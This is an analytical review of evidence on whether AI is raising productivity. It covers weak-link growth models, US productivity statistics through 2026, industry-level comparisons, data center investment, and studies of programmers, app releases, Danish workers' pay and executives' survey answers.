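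Jones also gives historical reasons for patience. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

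Jones nonetheless writes in his published essay, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, though growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He told the San Francisco Fed's audience that he expected profound change over 25 years, but not necessarily over five. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes Jones's warning that the essay's perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions."

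### Whether AI will do the bottleneck tasks too

People who expect faster change mostly accept the arithmetic of weak links but doubt that the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this disagreement largely explains why AI researchers and company leaders forecast much more growth than economists do.

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti name some jobs that people will probably keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused dementia patient overnight. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs growth requires. If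 so, the value of σ would stop mattering, because human labor would no longer be the weak link.

Much of this follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model. A country can build robots far faster than it can raise and train people, so growth can rise sharply once machines do every task. The blogger is also right that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not reveal a recent break in the trend. But σ would still matter in a fully automated economy, because some machines would improve more slowly than others and hold back the rest. The blogger, too, expects energy limits to slow growth after 2030.

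The forecast depends mainly on robots arriving by 2030, and there is little evidence that they will. The author cites laboratory work on robot dexterity and assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. If capable robots arrive in the 2040s, this forecast and Jones's become much more alike.

Research could be an even more important bottleneck, because faster research might speed up everything else. Jones describes giving an AI model a growth theory problem that had taken him a couple of hours. It produced the right answer in five minutes, although it has made mistakes on other problems. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that even a mild change, such as greater use of computing in research, could double productivity growth. Doubling the 1.5 percent rate of the 2010s would add 1.5 percentage points a year, as much as the strongest past general-purpose technologies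 did.

But research also has weak links. The Gradient describes a laboratory where AI summarizes papers but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes. If each activity took half of the time, instant summaries would only double the pace. Similarly, Aghion and Bunel note that AI can suggest millions of new materials, but someone has to test them. Ideas may also keep getting harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, doubling research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 26 percent, before counting any feedback from the extra output. For research to speed up much more than this, AI would have to run experiments as well as plan them, which in many fields again requires capable robots.

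## US productivity through 2026, in total and by industry

US productivity growth has not been especially weak, though weak links could keep AI's effect on national output small for years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019. Both figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which is most of the private economy. If growth had stayed at 1.5 percent, an hour of work would now produce about 5 percent less.

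Productivity growth of 2.3 percent is close to the average since 1947 but well below the rate during the computer boom. From 1996 to 2004, output per hour in the slightly broader business sector grew by 3.3 percent a year, according to *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a review of the economy for the San Francisco Fed.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour | Source |
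|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | Li |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | Li |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualized | 4.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

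The pickup looks very small against some baselines. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, put recent growth at about 2 percent and called it only slightly above trend. His trend, from 2004 to 2019, included the last part of the computer boom, and he was writing in August, before the strong third-quarter figures came out.

### How far one quarter can mislead

The 4.9 percent is an annualized rate, which is how much output per hour would grow over a full year if the quarter's pace continued. Between the second and third quarters, output per hour rose about 1.2 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated an annualized rate of 3.6 percent, or 0.9 percent for the quarter, so the revision raised the estimated level of output per hour by only about 0.3 percent. Estimated growth over the year rose 0.3 percentage points, from the 2.1 percent in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business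 productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

Most of the revision came from new estimates of output. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that estimated growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for the quarter was revised from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. On October 30, when only the lower figure was available, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) put expected productivity growth for the quarter at slightly over 2 percent. Less than six weeks later, the official productivity figure was more than twice that.

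Swings like this are common because, as Klein explains, statisticians calculate output per hour from separate estimates of spending, prices and hours, all of which are prone to error. The swings matter much less over long periods. The revision that added 1.3 points to the third quarter added only about 0.05 points to the average since 2019.

The first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9 percent, according to the Productivity Institute. The consultancy Capital Economics wrote that the surge suggested the AI boom was bringing lasting benefits well beyond the value of the data centers. The Bureau has evidently lowered that estimate, because it now describes the 4.9 percent of 2026 as the highest rate since 2020. Its latest figures also imply that growth averaged only about 1.3 percent over the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

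After three good years, it is still unclear whether trend productivity growth has risen. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) models the economy as moving between long spells of fast and slow productivity growth. Using data through the end of 2025, the estimated probability that the economy is in a fast spell is 57 percent based on labor productivity, but only 21 percent based on utilization-adjusted TFP.

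The economists who ran the model also tested it on data only through 1997, the middle of the computer boom. The result was again uncertain, and labor productivity again gave the more hopeful signal. An uncertain reading today is therefore weak evidence against a boom, but also weak evidence for one, since a single past boom doesn't show how often labor productivity has sped up without TFP following.

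### A pickup that began before ChatGPT

Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, once the distortions of the pandemic had faded. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Syverson points to another possible cause that fits the timing better. Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates as the economy came out of the pandemic.

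Carollo and colleagues also think the pickup mostly predates generative AI, and they add that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The Kansas City Fed, by contrast, dates the generative AI era from the third quarter of 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only one of the first six months of that period.

The timing makes it very unlikely that AI started the pickup, but AI could still be helping to sustain it. Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth continues. If AI were helping a lot to sustain it, we might expect growth to have risen as AI use spread. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a tracker showing that the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31 percent to 41 percent in the year to November 2025. Yet output per hour grew by 2.4 percent over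 the latest year, about the same as its average since early 2023.

So if AI's contribution has been growing, some other contribution has probably been shrinking. That could easily have happened, because a burst of new businesses would raise growth only temporarily. The December revision also showed that one-year growth rates are uncertain by a few tenths of a percentage point, so a rise of that size in AI's contribution would be hard to detect.

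### Slower growth in hours

Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains the pickup without AI. He finds that output growth barely changed between 2013 to 2019 and the years through 2025, while annual growth in labor input fell by about 1.3 percentage points. Output per hour rose faster because firms added far fewer hours of work for about the same growth in output.

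Luck attributes this mainly to the end of labor hoarding, in which firms keep more workers than they need because they expect demand to recover. For example, if a firm kept 103 workers through 2021 for a job that needed 100, then reached 100 three years later by not replacing people who left, its output per worker would rise by about 1 percent a year. That growth would then stop because the firm would have no surplus workers left.

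A temporary gain like this would be a poor basis for government budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its forecast for the first time. Luck estimates that if the part of the pickup due to slower growth in hours disappeared, federal borrowing over ten years could be $2.2 trillion higher. The budget office's rule of thumb is that each 0.1 point of annual productivity growth changes ten-year borrowing by about $300 billion, so Luck's estimate corresponds to annual productivity growth roughly 0.7 points lower.

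Growth in hours would also slow if AI let firms do the same work with fewer people, so the slowdown is not by itself evidence against AI. Luck accepts this, so he compares the present with earlier episodes. From 1995 to 2000 output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. He thinks the present looks like 2009, when productivity jumped after the financial crisis because firms cut hours faster than output.

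The 1990s may be too high a standard for AI, because the supply of workers has been growing slowly. Li reports that unemployment has stayed close to 4.1 percent since late 2024 even as job growth declined, which indicates that the supply of workers and the demand for them slowed together. In an economy with few additional workers, a moderate technology boom might only keep output growing at its old pace. Stable unemployment near 4 percent is also quite unlike the aftermath of the financial crisis, when firms were laying off many workers.

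Also, the end of hoarding alone would not raise national productivity above its old trend, because a firm that sheds surplus workers should only see its output per worker return to normal. The Kansas City Fed finds that national output per hour was already above its pre-pandemic trend in late 2022 and has since moved further above it. Hoarding in some industries may still have masked gains in others.

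The third quarter of 2026 weakens Luck's case a little. Hours were flat while output grew at an annualized 4.9 percent, so the productivity gain came from the faster output growth that he had found missing. Over the full year, though, output grew by 2.6 percent, slightly below its 2.7 percent average since 2019, and hours grew by 0.2 percent, so the pattern he describes still held.

### What remains after adjusting for capital and utilization

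Luck's other argument from the national totals is that utilization-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026. The latest update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, from August 10, shows a fall of 0.42 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. The table gives each quarter's growth at an annualized rate.

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
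|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| TFP | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% |
| Utilization | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% |

This series does not yet include the strong third quarter of 2026. When the San Francisco Fed adds it, the equally strong third quarter of 2025 will drop out of the four-quarter window. The annualized rates for the other three quarters sum to about −4 percent, so the new quarter's rate would have to be about 4 percent to bring the total to zero.

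A rough calculation suggests that it will come close. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output in the business sector grew at an annualized 5.1 percent while hours fell by 0.2 percent. Assume that capital kept growing at about 3 percent, with a 40 percent share of income, and that workers' skills and the utilization rate did not change:

TFP growth = 5.1 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × −0.2) = about 4 percent

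Utilization-adjusted TFP would then have been roughly flat over the four quarters, much as Luck found. If firms also worked their staff and equipment harder in the third quarter, as they had in the previous four, adjusted TFP would have fallen.

His figure holds despite the strong quarter, but we can't learn much about technology from only four quarters. Adjusted TFP went from growing at 2.4 percent to shrinking at 2.2 percent within a year. American firms did not suddenly become worse at their work in early 2026, so most of that swing must come from errors in measuring output, inputs and utilization.

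Longer periods are more useful. Li finds that TFP, adjusted for utilization (how hard workers and machines are used), has grown by 0.7 percent a year since early 2023, compared with 0.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 2 percent during the computer boom. Capital deepening and higher utilization have together contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour since 2023, nearly twice as much as from 2005 to 2022. Growth in output per hour rose by about 1 percentage point between the two periods. Capital and utilization account for roughly 0.6 points of the increase, TFP for 0.2, and changes in the workforce and rounding for the rest.

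Luck's finding that capital grew more slowly than before the pandemic does not contradict this, because hours slowed too.

So the part of the pickup that most resembles better technology is about 0.2 points a year. AI may not account for all of this, and some of its effect may be in the capital figures instead.

### Whether heavy users of AI have sped up

If AI caused the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson tests this by calculating each sector's contribution to national productivity growth, which is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked. A sector with 10 percent of hours and 3 percent growth contributes 0.3 percentage points. He then compares the change in each sector's contribution between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of its firms that had adopted AI. The adoption figures come from a 2025 Census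 Bureau survey and give larger employers more weight.

Productivity growth tended to speed up more in sectors that had adopted more AI, but the correlation is weak enough that Syverson can't rule out chance. In retail, productivity growth sped up sharply even though few retailers had adopted AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be a coincidence.

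Syverson rightly calls this "thin statistical ice", because removing the sector that fits a pattern worst will strengthen almost any correlation. Retail's gain also suggests that something other than AI can produce a large acceleration. About half of the period from 2019 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, so even a strong correlation might reflect other changes, such as the move to remote work, which affected many of the office-based industries that later took up AI.

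The Kansas City Fed, using the same Census survey, found that industries in which AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. Differences in adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth among industries. But they accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s.

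The second result is better evidence of whether AI raised productivity growth, because comparing each industry with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between industries. Some industries, such as information, had rapid productivity growth long before generative AI and also adopted it quickly, so they strengthen the first correlation whether or not AI helped them. Bass and Leukhina (2025), in *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, found that productivity grew faster where AI use was more common, but also where more workers had been to college.

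Two other comparisons with the past also give little support to an AI effect. Li compared 2024 and 2025 with 2006 to 2019. Of the four sectors with the highest AI adoption, only professional services contributed more than before, while information, finance and education did not. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time. They would treat a widening gap between the groups as possible early evidence of gains from AI.

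Luck's test is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI caused the pickup. He used six measures of AI exposure, including one that draws on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries had the largest slowdowns in hours after 2022, or in which industries productivity sped up through 2024. His measure of labor hoarding did predict the slowdown in hours, even when he put it in the same regression as each of the AI measures.

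However, CSIS reports a relationship between hoarding and hours, which does not directly explain the faster growth in output per hour. Some of the relationship could also be due to measurement error. If the statistics overstated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to have hoarded workers then and shed them later, even if it did neither.

The industry data also end in 2024, when most people used AI as a chat assistant. Agents that carry out long tasks on their own spread mainly after that. Luck concludes that AI had not changed productivity across whole industries by 2024. This is strong evidence about the origin of the pickup, but we can infer little from it about 2026.

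The gains have also been unusually concentrated. The Kansas City Fed added up industries' contributions, starting with the smallest, and found that industries producing about 64 percent of the economy's output together contributed nothing. The other 36 percent accounted for all of the growth. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional services and real estate, which had also led in the 2010s, so the concentration may not come from early use of a new technology, though that could produce a similar pattern.

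### The information sector

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is the best candidate for an AI effect within a single industry. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. The sector's growth has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the latest figure is about 6 points higher than usual.

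Only 1.8 percent of American workers are in this sector, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of inflation-adjusted output. An extra 6 percentage points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national growth. The sector's acceleration is too recent to have started the national pickup, and Li's finding that the sector contributed no more than before covers only 2024 and 2025.

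This sector includes data centers, which produce a great deal with very few staff. When AI companies and their customers buy more computing, the sector's output per worker rises even if nobody there has changed how they work. The Kansas City Fed found that the sector's gains had already shifted away from broadcasting and telecommunications and toward data processing and publishing. Much of the 13.7 percent could therefore come from selling AI and computing power rather than from workers using AI. Those sales are real output, but they depend heavily on expensive new equipment.

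Stephen Brown of Capital Economics gives more credit to the use of AI. As Fortune reports, he noted that output in information and communications technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Overhiring during the pandemic could explain technology companies' earlier job cuts, but the cuts continued even as business boomed. He concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth.

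Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagrees about the job cuts. He called AI an excuse for undoing the earlier overhiring in an interview for 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An executive whose company had publicly blamed AI told him that the cuts were really "right-sizing." Data on output and employment alone can't show which explanation is right, because fewer people would produce more output under both.

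### Building data centers and using AI

Much of AI's effect on the US economy so far has come from companies' spending on data centers and the computers inside them. GDP includes this spending, minus imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and $6 billion of this goes to imported chips, the project adds $4 billion to US GDP.

Soto and colleagues approximated this calculation for the whole country by combining software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. These categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, mainly through software and computers. The net effect varied a lot from quarter to quarter because sharp rises in imports offset much of the investment.

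The boom continued in the third quarter of 2026, when investment grew at an annualized 12.7 percent. Baker attributes almost all of this to AI, but he also reports that real imports grew at a 19.7 percent rate, mostly because of chips and related products. Construction of business structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, partly because builders can't find enough workers. Some of the people building data centers would otherwise have built something else, so the AI projects add less to GDP than their size suggests.

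Building data centers can also raise productivity, even if nobody uses them. The newsletter incprodmonitor points out in *Higher U.S. Productivity Growth* that such projects need little labor for their value. Suppose an economy adds 1 percent to its output by building data centers, and this work takes half as many hours per dollar of output as the average job. Total hours rise by 0.5 percent, so output per hour rises by about 0.5 percent. The gain comes from a change in what the country produces, and it reverses if the construction stops.

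The boom may also have raised productivity by increasing demand. Baker thinks gains in AI-related stocks have encouraged richer households to spend more, and busier firms get more output from each paid hour. The utilization adjustment is meant to remove this effect, which may help explain why adjusted TFP looks so much weaker than output per hour.

None of these gains requires an accountant or a nurse to get more done with AI, which is the kind of gain that could spread through the economy and last after the building boom ends. Output per hour combines that kind of gain with all others, so a strong figure during a construction boom is ambiguous evidence that AI is making workers more productive.

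### Furman's change of view

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, had doubted that AI was visible in the national productivity figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those figures, he accepted Erik Brynjolfsson's claim that the gains from AI had begun to show. Imas summarizes his reasons. Output per hour was 2.2 percent above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from just before the pandemic. It had grown faster since late 2019 than in any other business cycle since 1973 except the computer boom. A growing number of studies had also found gains within businesses.

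The forecast is a useful benchmark because the budget office made it before the pandemic and ChatGPT. But productivity above the forecast shows only that something went better than expected. Furman needed the business studies to attribute the surprise to AI, and the timing and industry comparisons do little to support his conclusion.

By July he had estimated AI's contribution, telling 冯 that AI had perhaps added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019 and was not necessarily even the main reason for the pickup. He estimated that productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year over the period, which had by then made output per hour about 4 percent higher than it would have been with growth of 1.5 percent. AI would account for about an eighth of that difference.

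If the whole 0.5 points came after the release of ChatGPT, AI has added about 0.14 points a year. That is twice Acemoglu's estimated annual rate and about a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's, although theirs were forecasts for TFP. It also fits Carollo and colleagues' judgment that the effect appears small so far. Furman's change of view is therefore modest, since he now thinks AI's effect is in the data but is a minor part of the total.

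He expects further gains. He says some firms have become less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, and that work has produced little so far. Most firms have not used AI on a large scale, while perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and gained a great deal. As the others catch up, he expects labor productivity growth to settle at about 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. He rejects the idea that it will reach 10 percent. An extra percentage point of annual growth is at the bottom of the range for past general-purpose technologies.

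Mihov looked at much the same period and saw no AI effect in the national totals. He calculated that the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP then fell in 2026. The main difference is that Furman relies on output per hour and Mihov relies on TFP.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Comparing the US with other countries could help separate the effect of using AI from that of the American data center building boom, because workers elsewhere have access to much the same tools. US productivity rose 1.9 percent over the year to late 2025, which Capital Economics described as significantly stronger than in other developed economies. We would expect this gap if American firms were getting more out of AI, but equally if data center construction were raising the US figures.

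The United States adopted computers somewhat faster than Europe in the 1990s, and incprodmonitor suggests watching whether it again pulls ahead. The United Kingdom may complicate this test, because a column excerpted in OODA Loop's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* describes headline productivity growth as strong in both countries. One study that Imas cites also estimates that adopting AI raised European firms' labor productivity by 4 percent on average. If AI is helping firms on both sides of the Atlantic, the gap between national growth rates will understate its effect on each.

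## From faster tasks to firms' accounts

AI's effect is easier to separate from other influences in a single job or company than in a whole economy. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most studies of generative AI found that it raised workers' productivity by 15 to 50 percent. Much smaller gains have appeared in finished products, and smaller still in firms' revenue.

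### How much faster AI makes a task

The 14 percent gain in Acemoglu's forecast comes from a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer-service workers most. Customer service suits this kind of research because managers can count the problems each worker resolves. Like most research from the first years of generative AI, the study tested a tool that makes suggestions, not an agent that finishes the work.

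In early 2025, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent, although the programmers believed it had sped them up. This result is now mainly of historical interest because it reflects the tools of February to June 2025.

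METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took the returning group 18 percent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 percent less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the plausible range for each extends to 9 percent more time.

The estimated savings are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

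A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 4 percent less time with AI. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI saves about 20 percent of the time (110 hours become 88.4). If the programmer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is only 4 percent.

But 20 percent may overstate the gain, because without AI the programmer might never have done the 20-hour task. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that engineers without AI would build less or build differently, so the time AI saves on the code they now produce is an upper limit on the productivity gain. The missing tasks may also matter less than programmers think. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the trial and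 found a 6 percent speedup overall and a 12 percent speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### From code to finished software

A faster task matters to a firm only if the extra work reaches customers. Software is the best place to check whether it does, because programmers' systems record every stage from the first line of code to the finished program.

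*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the shared code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

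He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed, and estimated that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other statistical methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more. How much of the doubling AI caused is therefore uncertain.

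The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra ones did not come just from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, He and colleagues could not measure what the added code was worth to the company or its customers. They also think the results are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not restrict its use. The gain was about 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 and only 12 percent in older ones, so businesses that depend on old software may benefit less.

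By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, up from $42 the previous July. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, the spending comes to about $61 per extra pull request. That is small compared with a programmer's pay, but it excludes the time colleagues spent on review.

The strain appeared in code review. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company responded mainly by using AI reviewers, which raised the share of pull requests with an automated review from 19 to 84 percent. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Other programmers describe similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzes survey answers from 239 people, 78 percent of whom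 said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

Human review did not put a hard limit on output at this company, because managers could accept less review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no obvious loss of quality, though some faults take longer to appear.

Demirer and colleagues tracked the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer observed in the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who were privately using another AI tool.

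The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents carry out whole assignments alone. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
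|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Lines of code exaggerate the gain because AI tends to write wordy code. The commit figures may also be somewhat too high, since people often adopt a new tool as they begin a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a coding tool without AI, made 23 percent more commits in the long run.

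The drop from 179 percent more commits to 30 percent more releases is partly due to autonomous agents, which are included in the commit figure but not in the release figure because Demirer and colleagues could not isolate their effect on releases. With those agents excluded throughout, commits rise by 145 percent, projects by 39 percent and releases by 30 percent, so most of the drop remains.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, though. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year even if each one contains twice as many improvements.

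### A limit on what faster coding can do

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work such as checking and design, and AI has sped up the early stages most. From the autocomplete figures they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for tasks across the economy. Their model gives:

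rise at the next stage = (0.75 × (rise at this stage)⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Each rise is a multiple of the old level, so 2 means a doubling. The 0.75 measures how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and the exponents follow from the elasticity.

If AI wrote code infinitely fast and did nothing else, the first term would vanish and the number of files that developers work on would rise to 1.59 times its old level. Applying the formula again gives 1.32 for commits, 1.20 for pull requests, 1.14 for projects and 1.09 for releases, so releases would rise by only 9 percent, about as much as they already have with autocomplete.

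Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, so in this model they must also speed up later stages. The model is highly simplified and uses the same two numbers at every stage, but it suggests that better tools can shift the bottleneck as well as be limited by it.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer AI models have raised the gains. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on commits among its first adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release or the next, but by then few developers at the company studied were working without AI, so the comparison was imprecise.

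### More apps, but no more use

App store data show both how much new software is released and how much customers use it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after a long decline. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79 to 86 percent.

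Demirer and colleagues may go slightly too far in concluding that the additional apps have brought consumers little benefit. The share of iPhone apps that reached at least a small audience fell from 21 to 14 percent, but the number of new apps at least doubled, so more apps may be reaching an audience than before, even if people spend no more time on new apps in total. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which is what the 802 developers in He and colleagues' study were making.

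### Pay and hours in Denmark

Most jobs leave less detailed records than programming does, but tax authorities record pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked these records to a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

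By December 2024, chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains showed no detectable effect.

This is strong evidence about pay but weak evidence about productivity. A worker who gets 10 percent more done in the same hours for the same salary looks unchanged in these records. Humlum and Vestergaard had company revenue data only up to 2022, so they could not check whether employers had kept the gain. They put the average time saving at 3 percent in the abstract of an earlier version (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025). Even if workers had received half of this as higher pay, their earnings would have risen by only 1.5 percent, which the later study could not rule out.

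The lack of any effect among the heaviest users is more surprising. In workplaces that encouraged AI and provided both a chatbot and training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most people in the 11 occupations negotiate their pay every year, so savings that large could have affected their earnings within two years. Either employers kept nearly all of the benefit or workers overestimated how much time they saved.

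AI also created work. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI's output or complying with rules on its use, and another 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who had not used a chatbot at work, 10 percent had new duties because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. Comparing users with non-users doesn't capture the time these teachers lose to AI when they have to detect AI-written homework.

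The Danish records are two years old and cover the use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, so they can't show whether agents have since affected pay.

### What executives report

Executives can see a firm's revenue as well as its staffing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had changed each firm's output per worker, revenue and employment, and used the revenue and employment answers to calculate an implied gain in output per worker. If AI added 3 percent to a firm's revenue and 1 percent to its staff, for example, the implied gain was 2 percent.

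| Average effect of AI on output per worker | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that executives reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by their answers on revenue and staff | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Average implied gains in 2025 ranged from about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services to 0.8 percent in finance. Very few firms accounted for these gains, and at least three-quarters had an implied gain of zero or less.

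Neither row comes from a firm's books, although Baslandze and colleagues describe the difference between them as a gap between perceived and measured gains. Executives also had to estimate how much of any change in revenue was due to AI. The implied figure is probably more reliable because finance chiefs know their revenue and headcount well, while few firms measure output per worker directly.

Revenue can also understate or overstate productivity gains. If AI lets every accounting firm work more cheaply and competition pushes down fees, revenue per worker may not rise even though clients get more for their money. Official statistics try to correct for this by adjusting for prices. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival, however, gains revenue without adding to national output. Implied gains were most closely related to investing in AI to improve products or to reach and serve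 customers, so some of them may reflect revenue taken from rivals.

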